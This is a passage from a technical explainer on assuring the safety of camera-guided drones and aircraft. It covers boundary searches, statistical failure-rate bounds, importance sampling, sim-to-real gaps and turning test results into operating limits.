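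After 12 rounds, DaRePC had found a set of conditions in which the contract met the requirement, but the set had a hole. With ambient light close to its nominal strength, perception was poor when the sun's angle was between about 14 and 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles but with about half as much ambient light, perception was reliable because the sun compensated for the dim surroundings. Separate limits on ambient light and sun angle could not describe this shape.

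Li and colleagues also tested a wider range of starting heights, 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. This time DaRePC returned a counterexample, a set of starting states and light conditions from which all 30 test flights failed.

In the second case study, a quadrotor flies through a series of gates in a laboratory. The simulator used a neural radiance field of the real room and could add fog or dim the light. The drone estimates its position with a particle filter, which tracks many candidate positions, updates each using a model of the drone's motion and gives more weight to those that best match the camera image. The starting positions spanned only 2 centimetres in each direction. After 23 rounds, the remaining conditions formed a compact region around clear air and bright light.

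Li and colleagues checked both maps by simulating flights with the actual perception software, inside and outside the mapped conditions. The last two rows of the table follow from their counts.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the samples used for fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along the test flights inside | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Failures inside the mapped conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
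| Failures outside | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| Failure rate inside, upper limit at 95% confidence | 10% | 14% |
| Failure rate outside, lower limit at 95% confidence | 49% | 78% |

The maps clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, but Li and colleagues go too far in describing the drone's mapped conditions as "proved safe". Their proof works one time step at a time. If the drone is in one of the computed states and its estimate conforms to the contract, its next state is also one of the computed states. After a single estimate outside the contract, the guarantee no longer holds for later steps, and more than a quarter of the drone's samples were outside it.

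The landing aircraft did better, but its 30 test flights averaged about 14 non-conforming estimates each. One flight left the computed set of states but still met the requirement. The aircraft may have had time to correct many of these errors, but the proof does not cover them.

The evidence that the mapped conditions are safe therefore comes mainly from a few test flights. A drone that fails in 14% of its flights still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row.

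### Choosing tests near the boundary

Engineers can also learn the boundary from passes and failures, without a contract. This is easy with one parameter. Suppose the delivery drone fails below some level of visibility and lands correctly above it. An engineer can test the middle of the range from 50 to 1,000 metres, then the middle of whichever half contains the limit, and so on. Seven flights locate the limit to within 8 metres, whereas testing every 8 metres would take about 120.

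With several parameters, a surrogate model can choose the tests. Bayesian optimisation, described earlier, looks for the lowest score, so it may keep testing conditions already known to be bad. A boundary search picks scenarios whose predicted score is close to zero or very uncertain. Suppose the model predicts −0.30 for scenario A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and +0.05 for scenario B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An optimiser that subtracts two standard deviations and picks the lowest result gets −0.40 for A and −0.15 for B, so it tests A. A boundary search does the same with the absolute value of the prediction, which gives 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20 for A and 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 for B, so it tests B. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a rule of this kind and choose some tests at random in case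 there is another failing region.

NASA's statistical testing tool, SYSAI, combines a boundary search with a surrogate model made of regression trees, which divide the parameter ranges into regions and fit a simple model in each. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* applies SYSAI to an aircraft that taxis by camera, using a neural network and a simple controller much like TaxiNet's. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* reports that each simulated run of this system takes about three minutes. A thousand runs would take more than two days, so it is important to choose tests well.

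He and colleagues varied the brightness and contrast of the camera image and found that the boundary was curved, so the tolerable brightness depended on the contrast. They also added a small black square to the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square had little effect in most positions but caused large steering errors near the horizon and the aircraft's front wheel. SYSAI represents such regions as geometric shapes, which are easier for an engineer to read than a list of test results.

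In another experiment, the success rate dropped sharply after 1 pm, when the wing's shadow reached the runway, which agrees with the shadow experiment by Fremont and colleagues. The brightness tests also included a run that failed because the aircraft ran out of fuel. A boundary search that attributed every failure to brightness would run more tests at that setting, so engineers need to remove unrelated failures before they rely on the map.

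### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Developers who already have many flight records may want to draw the boundary around them. The simplest shape is the convex hull, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the points. This would be unsafe for the delivery drone, because the hull of its successful landings would cut across the corner where low sun and fog make landings fail, and enclose half of it.

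Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition instead. Its value is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. If *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the values of these functions at some new condition, its overall affinity with the records is

*a* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

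If two nearby records have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the new condition has an affinity of 0.8. The condition is inside the boundary if its affinity exceeds a threshold, which the method sets using held-out records. Developers can also supply conditions they know are outside the boundary, and the method narrows the nearby functions until the affinities of those conditions fall below a fixed limit.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on data from the vertical part of a prototype of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They marked one region as excluded and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them, and the new method accepted 4.2%. Supplying points from the region as known exclusions reduced the new method's rate to 0.55%. At its calibrated threshold, however, the new method accepted only 59% of the test points that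 belonged inside, because the records did not cover the rest.

The resulting boundary encloses the conditions with plenty of data. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that this includes any dangerous condition that appears in the records. To approximate an operating envelope this way, a developer would have to use only the conditions of successful flights and add the failures as known exclusions.

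### AutoODD: audits led by a language model

If the developer cannot express the conditions as numbers, the search can use words. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) gives a language model five lists of terms for the time of day, clouds, background, season and weather, which allow 1,440 combinations. The language model picks a combination, such as a twilight flight past tall mountains in fog, and an image generator draws it. The test program then adds an aircraft that follows a recorded flight path and checks whether AirTrack, a vision system for avoiding other aircraft, detects it.

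Gaussian processes estimate how likely each combination is to cause a failure, using numerical representations of the words that place similar meanings close together. In a fixed fraction of the steps, their choice replaces the language model's. This version found failures faster than one in which the replacement was random. It also did better than a version in which the language model could query the Gaussian processes at any step, partly because that version sometimes repeated earlier tests.

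Martin and colleagues first tried the method on a network that reads coloured digits, which they had trained without certain examples. The method worked much better when they had left out one whole digit or colour than when they had left out ten random digit-colour combinations. It therefore suits failures that follow a pattern but can miss isolated ones.

AutoODD does less than its name suggests, because its audit tests only the detector and not whether a missed aircraft would lead to a collision. A failure may also come from an artifact in the generated image rather than the weather it depicts. The audit is most useful for suggesting conditions to test in closed-loop simulation.

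### What flights without a failure can prove

A failure rate has to be estimated from flights that represent normal use. It cannot be taken directly from flights chosen by a search, because the search is designed to pick difficult scenarios. In the study by Shrinah and colleagues, for example, 42% of the selected scenes were dangerous, but that figure is not an estimate of how often the drone would get into danger on its missions.

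Suppose instead that engineers draw *n* flights at random from the conditions of normal use, and none fails. The true failure rate *q* need not be zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately *q* = 3/*n*

If n flights all succeed, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 flights without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 flights fails, it rises to about 0.16%. Showing that fewer than one flight in 100,000 fails would require 300,000 flights without a failure, or 26 days of simulation at 7.5 seconds per landing.

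The rule assumes that the flights are independent and that the software stays the same. If engineers repair a fault after a failed flight, they cannot simply count the earlier successes toward the new version. They also cannot treat 1,000 images from one landing as 1,000 independent tests, because an error in one image often recurs in the next.

### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most randomly chosen flights are uneventful. Importance sampling tests the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in normal use, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this. If *μ* is the probability density of a scenario *s* in normal use and *π* is its density in the test, the weight is *w*(*s*) = *μ*(*s*) / *π*(*s*), and the estimated failure rate after *N* flights is

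*q̂* = (1/*N*) × the sum of *w*(*s*) over all failed flights

Suppose an improved version of the delivery drone fails only sometimes in low sun and fog, and 1% of deliveries at a site take place in those conditions. Engineers simulate 1,000 landings, drawing half from low sun and fog and half from the site's normal mix of conditions, so about 505 landings take place in low sun and fog. Each of these has a weight of 0.01 / 0.505, or about 0.0198, and every other landing has a weight of 0.99 / 0.495 = 2. If 101 landings fail, all of them in low sun and fog, the estimated failure rate is 101 × 0.0198 / 1,000, or about 0.2%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10.1%.

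An ordinary random test of 1,000 landings would contain only about two failures, and it would take about 56,000 landings to match the precision of this estimate. This reduction in landings depends on knowing where the failures are. If one of the other landings had failed, its weight of 2 would have doubled the estimated rate to 0.4%.

The engineers should not sample only landings in low sun and fog, because they would then never notice a failure in other weather. Dietrich and colleagues always mix scenarios from normal use into the test. If a share *α* of the scenarios comes from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal use, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*), which limits how much a single unexpected failure can change the estimate.

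An estimate is not yet a guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues show that with confidence 1 − *β* the true rate is at most

*q̂* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*) / *N*) + 7 ln(2/*β*) / (3(*N* − 1)(1 − *α*))

where *V* is the variance of the weighted results, counting each successful flight as zero. In the delivery example, this gives an upper limit of about 2% at 95% confidence, ten times the estimate, mostly because of the last term. An ordinary test with two failures in 1,000 landings gives a limit of 0.63%. With 100,000 landings, both limits are about 0.22%, and importance sampling gains the advantage only with larger tests. For a small test it can therefore give a much better estimate but a worse guarantee.

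In the method's published drone test, Dietrich and colleagues simulated a quadrotor without a camera, which had to climb above 0.92 metres within a second and stay between that height and 1.5 metres until the end of a five-second flight. They first learned a region where failures occurred, which missed some of them, and then drew 15% of their samples from it. With a million samples and 99.9999% confidence, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%. Few developers could repeat this with a vision system, because a million camera-based landings would take about three months.

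Long flights with changing gusts are also difficult, because a flight's weight is the product of the weights at every step and can become extremely small or large. If the test makes each second's gust 1.25 times as likely as in normal use, a one-minute flight has a weight of about 0.0000015. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a method in which the choice of disturbance depends on the system's current state. On four simulated systems, this method estimated failure rates more accurately than ordinary sampling or earlier forms of importance sampling.

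### The assumed mix of conditions

Every failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94% on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and 86% on the opposite mix. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, which is the mix the customer will encounter, the accuracy is 90.7%.

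Estimating how often a drone will fail requires knowing how often conditions occur together, as well as how often each occurs. Suppose 10% of deliveries at a site take place in low sun and 4% in fog. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.4% of deliveries. But fog often forms overnight and clears during the morning, so foggy deliveries may be more likely to take place in low sun. If half of them do, the two coincide in 2% of deliveries. For a drone that always fails in this combination, these failures will be five times as frequent as they would be if the conditions were unrelated.

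Wiesbrock proposes a way to build such dependencies into a test. Experts divide the conditions into classes, estimate how common each class is and describe how one condition affects another, for example how the season affects the temperature. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for automatic trains. The experts' figures may be wrong, but Wiesbrock argues that even a rough model gives better results than testing every combination equally often.

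DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* similarly describes the guarantee from importance sampling as conditional on the assumed operating conditions and on a simulator that represents the real system well enough. DNV assesses and certifies technical systems, and it employs one of the researchers behind the quadrotor test.

A developer can avoid repeating the whole test for each new site by recording a separate failure rate for each class of conditions. The rate at a new site is then the average of these rates, weighted by how often each class occurs there. This works only if the drone is about equally likely to fail under all the conditions in a class. If one class contained both thin mist and thick fog, a site with mostly thick fog would have more failures than the weighted average predicts.

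The calculation also reveals conditions with too few test flights. Suppose only five test flights took place in snow and all succeeded. Five successes are compatible with a failure rate in snow of up to 45% at 95% confidence. This uncertainty made little difference to the overall rate at the original site, where it hardly ever snows. But at a site where one delivery in ten takes place in snow, failures in snow could affect up to 4.5% of all deliveries, so the developer would need to simulate many more snowy landings before flying there.

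## How far simulated failures hold in real flight

A boundary or failure rate measured in simulation may not hold for the real drone. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in real flight under nominally equal conditions. It can mislead developers by producing spurious failures, which occur in simulation but would not occur in real flight, perhaps because the simulator renders fog thicker than real fog at the same visibility. It can also lead to missed failures, which occur in real flight but not in simulation, perhaps because the simulator does not model glare from wet paving stones.

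### Why missed failures are worse

If a failure occurs only in simulation, engineers may needlessly retrain a working network or narrow the operational design domain (ODD), but they can discover the mistake by flying the scenario with a real drone. A simulation that misses a real failure leads the developer to declare dangerous conditions safe.

Missed failures are also harder to count. Engineers can check the short list of simulated failures one by one, but a missed failure could be anywhere among the thousands of scenarios that passed in simulation. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of these scenarios fail in real flight would take about 300 successful flights, each in a scenario drawn at random from them.

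The network that flies the racing drone in *SkyDreamer* often learned in simulation to switch the motors between full power and off. This worked well in simulated races, but it overheats real motors and can burn them out. The simulator does not model motor temperature, so no search over its parameters could have found the problem. The developers solved it by penalising abrupt changes in the motor commands during training.

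### Where the gap comes from

Simulated images lack much of what a real camera records. The racing drone finds gates with a network that marks which pixels belong to a gate. For plain orange gates, 200 hand-labelled photographs were enough to train this network almost perfectly. Dark blue gates were harder, and the network sometimes mistook machinery in the hall for a gate. The team had to cover one object that the network misclassified every time. The simulator drew only the outlines of the gates, so the network could not mistake other objects for gates in simulation. The real camera also records each image line by line, which skews the picture when the drone turns quickly.

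Other sensors have faults that a simple simulation leaves out. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. A raindrop close to the sensor can reflect enough light to register as an obstacle, and wet ground can reflect the pulse away so nothing comes back. A simulator that traces each pulse to the nearest solid surface produces neither error. Amazon's MK30 drone reportedly crashed twice in light rain.

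*Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (Schroder, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone whose satellite-based position estimate drifted, probably because of poor weather. The drone places each obstacle on its map relative to its own estimated position, so the drift created false obstacles, which sometimes left the path planner with no valid route.

Air behaves differently near the ground. The air that the rotors push down cannot escape freely, which increases their thrust. For a single helicopter rotor of radius *R* at height *z*, a classic approximation is

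thrust near the ground / thrust in open air = 1 / (1 − (*R* / 4*z*)²)

For a rotor with a radius of 12 centimetres, the formula gives a thrust gain of 1.6% at a height of 24 centimetres, 7% at 12 centimetres and 33% at 6 centimetres. These figures are only a rough guide for a quadrotor, because the airflows from its four rotors interact. The extra thrust can make the drone float just before touchdown, which gives the wind more time to push it sideways. Near a wall, some of the air spreads across the floor, rises along the wall and re-enters the nearest rotors. Those rotors can lose thrust, which tilts the drone towards the wall. A simulator that calculates thrust from motor speed alone does not reproduce these effects.

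For wind, the duration of the gusts matters as well as their strength. Suppose the wind drift in the earlier landing equation swings back and forth with amplitude *W* and period *P*. The drone then swings around the pad's centre with amplitude

*W* / √(*k*² + (2π/*P*)²)

With *k* = 0.5 per second and a drift of up to 0.2 metres per second, gusts with a period of 2 seconds displace the drone by 6 centimetres. Gusts with a period of 20 seconds displace it by 34 centimetres, which is more than the 30-centimetre gap to the courtyard wall. A simulator with gusts of the right strength but the wrong period could therefore miss a collision.

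Delay between sensing and action can make a stable drone unstable. If a controller reduces an error at rate *k* but acts on information *τ* seconds old, the error dies away only if *k* × *τ* is below π/2, or about 1.57. The slow controller that centres the drone over the pad could tolerate a delay of three seconds. A controller that levels the drone has to react much faster, and if its *k* is 20 per second, it tolerates at most 79 milliseconds. *E2E-Fly* measured a communication delay of about 90 milliseconds when a computer on the ground controlled the drone by radio, and less than 30 milliseconds with an onboard computer. The same software might therefore fly the drone steadily from an onboard computer but make it oscillate when run from the ground.

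Finally, a real drone's motors lose top speed as its battery drains, and worn bearings or chipped propellers can make one corner of the drone weaker than the others. In one flight of the racing drone, the top motor speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second. Thrust grows roughly with the square of motor speed, so the drone lost more than half of its maximum thrust. A search that starts every simulated landing with a full battery would miss failures that occur only at the end of a long delivery.

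### Comparing paired flights

The direct way to measure the gap is to fly the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. Suppose the developer of the invented delivery drone selects 100 scenarios, records whether each landing succeeds in simulation, and then flies each scenario once with the real drone:

| | Fails in real flight | Succeeds in real flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
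| Succeeds in simulation | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The simulated and real results agree in 86 of the 100 scenarios, but a simulator in which every landing succeeded would have agreed in 82. Separate figures for simulated failures and successes are more useful than overall agreement. Of the 20 simulated failures, 12 (60%) also occurred in real flight and 8 were spurious. Of the 80 simulated successes, 6 (7.5%) failed in real flight.

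The developer chose many difficult scenarios, so these totals do not represent normal use. Suppose only 1% of normal landings fail in simulation. If the rates in the two rows still apply, 0.6% of all landings fail both in simulation and in real flight, and 7.4% fail only in real flight. The real failure rate is about 8%, eight times the simulated rate, and more than nine in ten real failures happen in scenarios that passed in simulation.

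This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only six failures in 80 flights, so the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 16%. The share may also be lower in normal use if the developer mostly chose scenarios close to the edge of the envelope.

Simulated and real outcomes would sometimes differ even with a perfect simulator, because repeated flights can end differently. If a landing has a 30% chance of failure both in simulation and in reality, one simulated flight and one real flight will have different outcomes 42% of the time. For such scenarios, engineers have to repeat both flights and compare the failure rates.

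Many real-world checks cover only the first row of the table. In their work on GARL, Liang and colleagues ran the tested landing software on a real drone to see whether failures found in simulation would recur. To avoid damage in the collision scenarios, they had the drone hover while the software detected obstacles and planned a descent, then checked the planned path for a collision without flying it. These tests supported their explanation that the planner was nearly blind to low objects such as a dog. They also confirmed that the planner could misjudge the space occupied by an object moving nearby, which in simulation had made it abort the landing with an error.

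Testing with a hovering drone can show that a plan is bad, but it can't show collisions caused by following a good plan inaccurately. In the simulations, small deviations from the planned path were enough to make the drone hit branches near the marker. The real tests also could not be used to estimate how many real failures the simulator had missed, because they started from simulated failures.

### Rankings and matched images

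A simulator can be wrong about which flights fail and still be useful for a search. Suppose four landings have robustness scores of +0.40, +0.30, +0.15 and −0.05 in simulation, where a negative score means failure, and each scores 0.2 lower in real flight. The order is the same, so a search that follows the simulated scores will still move towards the most dangerous conditions. But the third landing passes in simulation with +0.15 and fails in real flight with −0.05.

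A rank correlation measures how closely the simulated and real scores agree in order. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the difference in scores is also steady, engineers can correct for it by requiring a simulated score of at least +0.2. Comparing flight paths gives more detail than comparing scores. Surrealist compared them when reconstructing a logged flight, to match a simulated obstacle to a real one.

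Engineers can measure the gap in perception alone by photographing the landing pad from measured positions, rendering the same views under the same sun and visibility, and running the network on both sets of images. They should compare how often large errors occur, because averages can hide them. If the error exceeds 0.4 metres in one of 1,000 rendered images but in 20 of 1,000 photographs, the simulator understates how often the network makes the errors that cause failed landings.

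The engineers should also compare how long errors last, because a lasting error shifts the landing point much more than a brief one. Twenty bad photographs from one descent are therefore more worrying than twenty from different descents.

Matched images are cheaper than paired flights and carry no risk of a crash, since a person can hold the camera. But they require accurate measurements of the camera's position, and they do not test the effects of wind, delay or weak motors.

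### Adding real hardware step by step

Developers can gradually replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones. Before using any hardware, they can run the software in a second simulator. *E2E-Fly*, for example, moves networks trained in its own simulator to AirSim. A second simulator exposes behaviour that depends on the peculiarities of the first, but both can omit the same thing.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on some of the drone's real electronics while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and calculates the drone's motion. This shows whether the onboard computer is fast enough. It can also reveal that the network on the drone differs from the one that passed earlier tests, because developers often convert a network into a faster format for a small computer. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* reports that this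 conversion slightly reduced the accuracy of a marker detector, which then needed further tuning.

A real drone can also fly using simulated images, as in *VizFlyt* (Srivastava, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a system developed for teaching. The drone flies in an empty space surrounded by nets, where 14 cameras track its position and orientation. More than 100 times a second, a computer uses these measurements to render what the drone would see in a scene reconstructed with Gaussian splatting. The navigation software runs on these images and sends commands to the drone by Wi-Fi from a small computer on a table, of a type that drones can carry.

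Another program counts a collision when any part of the reconstructed scene lies within a fixed distance of the drone, then commands the real drone to land. The drone can therefore fly scenarios in which a collision is likely. In an earlier version of the course with real obstacles, students reported an average of more than 20 crashes per project. During eight months of VizFlyt testing by nine people, repairs cost only $125.

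These flights include real motors, batteries and delays, although the delay over Wi-Fi may differ from that of an onboard computer. The images still have the limitations of the reconstruction, such as fixed lighting, and the virtual walls do not disturb the air. If the delivery drone passed a courtyard test in this system, its developer would still not know whether air rising along the real wall could push it off course.

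### A marker-landing drone at each stage

The most detailed account of a drone's progress from simulation to outdoor flight covers the marker-landing system in the *Step-by-Step Guide*. Schroder and colleagues report most of its failure rates. They tested three versions in simulation, which landed successfully in 24.7%, 42% and 84% of attempts. Only the third went on to the later stages, because the researchers considered the other two unsafe to fly near trees and water.

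| Stage | Result for the third version | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a desktop computer | 84% landed, 3.3% collided | Drone overshot sharp corners or changed its path too late |
| Simulated flight with the onboard computer | 72% landed, 14% collided | Computer planned new paths too slowly |
| Indoor flight on a safety line | Landed within about 5 cm of the centre | Poor recovery after losing sight of the marker |
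| Outdoor flight | Landed about 15 cm from the centre | Gusts, drifting satellite position, false obstacles, changing light |

The second stage measures a single source of the gap most clearly. The software flew the same kinds of scenario as before, but on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. All four processor cores were heavily loaded, and the computer sometimes failed to produce a new path in time when the drone discovered a new obstacle ahead. Collisions rose from 5 to 21 in 150 runs, more than chance would explain if the runs were independent. The published outcomes cover only 92% of the runs at this stage, so how the rest ended is unclear.

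In response to the indoor flights, the team smoothed the marker detections over time and made the drone hover and search if it lost the marker. Outdoors, gusts during the final descent caused most of the landing error, so the team adjusted the controller to resist them more strongly. The team also replaced the flight controller with one that had better motion sensors. A landing error of 15 centimetres is harmless on an open lawn, but it would use up half of the 30-centimetre gap in the invented courtyard.

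Each stage therefore revealed failures that the previous stage had missed. However, we cannot fill in the two-by-two table from these results. The outdoor scenarios were simpler than the simulated ones because the available airspace was limited, and the published real-flight results give landing accuracy instead of the share of landings that failed. Since the first two versions never flew, nobody knows how many of their simulated collisions would have happened in reality.

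### Measuring the real drone

Developers can narrow the gap between simulated and real flight by measuring the drone and putting the results into the simulator. For *E2E-Fly*, the team mounted a motor and propeller on a test stand and recorded the thrust at settings from 0 to 100%. They then switched the motor between 5% and 95% to measure how quickly it responds. To measure the delay between command and response, they commanded a sudden rotation on the real drone and adjusted the delay in the simulator until the two responses matched. With these measurements, networks that received the drone's position directly worked on the real drone after training without simulated sensor noise.

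Tasks that depended on a depth camera still needed noise. The team added it to the reciprocal of the distance, because a stereo camera calculates distance from the shift between its two images, which is inversely proportional to the distance. An error of 0.01 per metre in the reciprocal changes a distance of 2 metres by about 4 centimetres, but one of 10 metres by about 1 metre. Adding the same error in centimetres at every distance would greatly understate the uncertainty in the distance to faraway obstacles.

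Accurate dynamics matter most at high speed. Many simulators used to train obstacle avoidance treat the drone as a point that follows any path, but a real drone must tilt before it can turn. In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network in a simulator that included this rotation and matched the real drone's responses. The network then flew the drone outdoors in places it had not seen, at up to 7.5 metres per second, without further training.

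### Varying what nobody can measure

Domain randomisation deals with uncertainty by changing the simulator from one training flight to the next. Training flights for the SkyDreamer network varied the motors' minimum and maximum speeds by up to 20% and most other physical properties by up to 30%. They also varied the camera's upward tilt between 45 and 55 degrees, and included delays of 33 milliseconds for images and 11 milliseconds for commands. The drone travels 0.9 metres during the combined 44-millisecond delay at its top speed of 21 metres per second.

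The team treated the images separately, training a generative network on about 4,000 real and simulated gate outlines to make the simulated ones look more like the imperfect real ones. The training needed no labels or matching pairs. The team also thinned half of the outlines and skewed them to imitate the camera's line-by-line recording.

According to *E2E-Fly*, too little randomisation leaves a network unprepared for the real world, while too much slows training. Randomisation trains a network to work in many slightly wrong simulators, one of which may resemble reality, but it does not make the simulator itself more accurate.

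The same idea is useful in testing. If engineers do not know how much thrust the delivery drone gains near the ground, they can make the gain a scenario parameter and vary it, for example from 0 to 40%. Success across the whole range is stronger evidence that the real drone will land safely than success at a single guessed value. The wider range will produce more spurious failures, because some of the tested values never occur in reality.

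### Learning the remaining error

Even a carefully measured simulator makes errors, and flight logs can show how large they are. Let *f*(*s*, *u*) be the acceleration that the simulator predicts for a drone in state *s* with motor commands *u*. A residual model *r* estimates what is missing:

real acceleration ≈ *f*(*s*, *u*) + *r*(*s*, *u*)

To fit *r*, engineers subtract the simulator's predicted acceleration from the measured one at each moment in the logs, then train a model to predict the difference. If the simulator predicts no vertical acceleration 10 centimetres above the pad, but the real drone accelerates upwards at 0.6 metres per second squared, the model learns to add 0.6 there, even if nobody has worked out the aerodynamics. The same method can correct the simulated errors of a perception network, using photographs taken from known positions.

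The correction is reliable only in conditions that the logs cover. Developers usually have many logs of calm, successful flights but few of flights close to failure, which the search needs to predict. Near the edge of the envelope, a flexible model fitted to calm landings may barely correct the simulator, or may make its predictions wildly wrong. Engineers should therefore test the corrected simulator on flights they did not use to fit it, including some in worse weather.

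### Adapting during the flight

A drone can also estimate its own properties while it flies. During training, the SkyDreamer network learned to estimate quantities that were available in the simulator but that the drone could not measure directly, such as its maximum motor speed and camera angle. In simulation, many of these estimates settled within about a second, before the drone reached the first gate.

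This helped in the real flight with the draining battery. The top motor speed fell below the lowest value in training, and it had never changed during a training flight. The network still tracked the drop and adjusted the drone's path, and the drone completed all five laps.

The network estimated maximum thrust well but could not identify drag, and some estimates drifted during longer flights. Adaptation also makes testing harder, because the drone's reaction to a gust depends on what it has learned earlier in the flight. A simulated test that starts just above the landing pad would leave out the earlier flight.

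### Seventy-five laps without a crash

The racing drone's onboard network turns camera images directly into motor commands. With these methods, the drone completed 15 flights of five laps each on three small tracks without a crash. On a larger track, five of six flights succeeded, although the drone touched a gate in three of them.

The flights are weaker evidence of reliability. Laps in the same flight share a battery, camera position and lighting, so the 15 flights are a better basis for a failure rate than the 75 laps. With no failures in 15 flights, the failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The count excludes a flight that the team aborted because the drone did not register passing a gate. Counting that flight as a failure raises the limit to 26%.

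Success on a known track also does not show that the simulator predicts failures. The network had trained on simulated versions of the same tracks, with the gates' positions given in advance. In the two-by-two table, the completed laps count as successes in both simulation and reality, and even a simulator that could not represent any failure would have predicted them correctly.

The failed flight on the larger track would be more informative. A calibration before takeoff had shown that the drone's camera angles were outside the range used in training, which the team considers the likely cause of the crash. They could test this by entering the measured angles into the simulator and repeating the flight. If the simulated drone also crashed, and one with angles inside the range did not, the simulator would have distinguished a real failure from a real success. To measure how often it can do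 this, a developer has to record its predictions before takeoff, then fly both the scenarios where it predicts failure and those where it predicts success, using virtual obstacles wherever it predicts a collision.

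## Turning the bounds into specifications, data requirements and monitors

A measured boundary makes a drone safer only when people act on it. The invented delivery drone misses its pad when the sun is below 20 degrees and visibility is below 200 metres. The dispatcher needs that boundary as a rule for when to keep the drone on the ground, the people who train the network need it as an accuracy requirement, and the test team needs it as a list of images to collect.

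### An operating limit and a requirement on the network

The operating limit needs a margin because engineers know neither the boundary nor the weather exactly. Suppose the tests located the visibility limit to within 8 metres and the sun limit to within 1 degree, and that the visibility sensor can read up to 20% too high. The true visibility must then be at least 208 metres, which the sensor could report as 250. Engineers can calculate the sun's height from the date, time and place, so it needs no allowance for sensor error. The limit becomes "do not descend when the sun is below 21 degrees and measured visibility is below 250 metres".

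The people who train the network cannot control the wind, so their requirement has to be a tolerable error in the estimated position. The earlier landing equation supplies it. Suppose the uncancelled wind drift is at most 0.1 metres per second, which shifts the landing point by 0.2 metres. The network's error may be up to 1 metre early in the descent and up to 0.25 metres in the last six seconds. Six seconds before touchdown, the drone is then at most 1.2 metres from the centre once it has settled over the pad. By touchdown, 5% of that distance remains, and the later error and the wind contribute the rest:

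0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.25) = 0.49 metres

This just meets the 0.5-metre requirement on an open lawn. In the courtyard, the wind shift alone uses up 0.2 of the 0.3 metres between the rotors and the wall, so a steady error of more than 0.1 metres towards the wall would cause a collision. The developer can require a more accurate network or exclude such courtyards from the operational design domain (ODD).

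The requirement should also specify how often the network must stay within these limits, for example in 99% of landings (not 99% of images) in each part of the ODD.

### Dividing the operating domain among subsystems

Aviation engineers routinely divide an aircraft's requirements among its subsystems and components. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) divides operating conditions in the same way. It starts from the operational domain of the whole aircraft and allocates part of it to each subsystem. The next level down is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The lowest level is the model itself. Each level has its own ODD, which can be narrower than the aircraft's domain,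 or wider to leave a reserve.

Their example is a learned component used during takeoff. Its specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The developers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes at sea level and above. The rest of the component then has to recognise a takeoff from below sea level and handle it without the model. The speed limit may also be a mistake. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so unless the developers meant to exclude them, the specification is missing a requirement, and they may only discover this in operation.

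Allocation can turn a limit on one parameter into a limit on another. Wind does not appear in the delivery drone's camera images, but the drone tilts to resist it, which tilts the camera. A wind limit of 8 metres per second for the drone might therefore become a tilt limit of 12 degrees for the network.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, defines both sets of limits for a drone that stands in for an air taxi. The drone uses a network to detect people on the landing site.

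| Parameter | Whole aircraft | Person-detecting network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 metres | 20 to 50 metres |
| Speed | 0 to 15 metres per second | 0 to 10 metres per second |
| Camera angle | −45 to +45 degrees | −10 to +10 degrees |

The network's ODD in the table ends 20 metres above the ground, so it does not cover a person who walks onto the site during the last part of the landing. Another sensor, a person on the ground or a fence would have to cover those last 20 metres.

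### Ranges, combinations and frequencies

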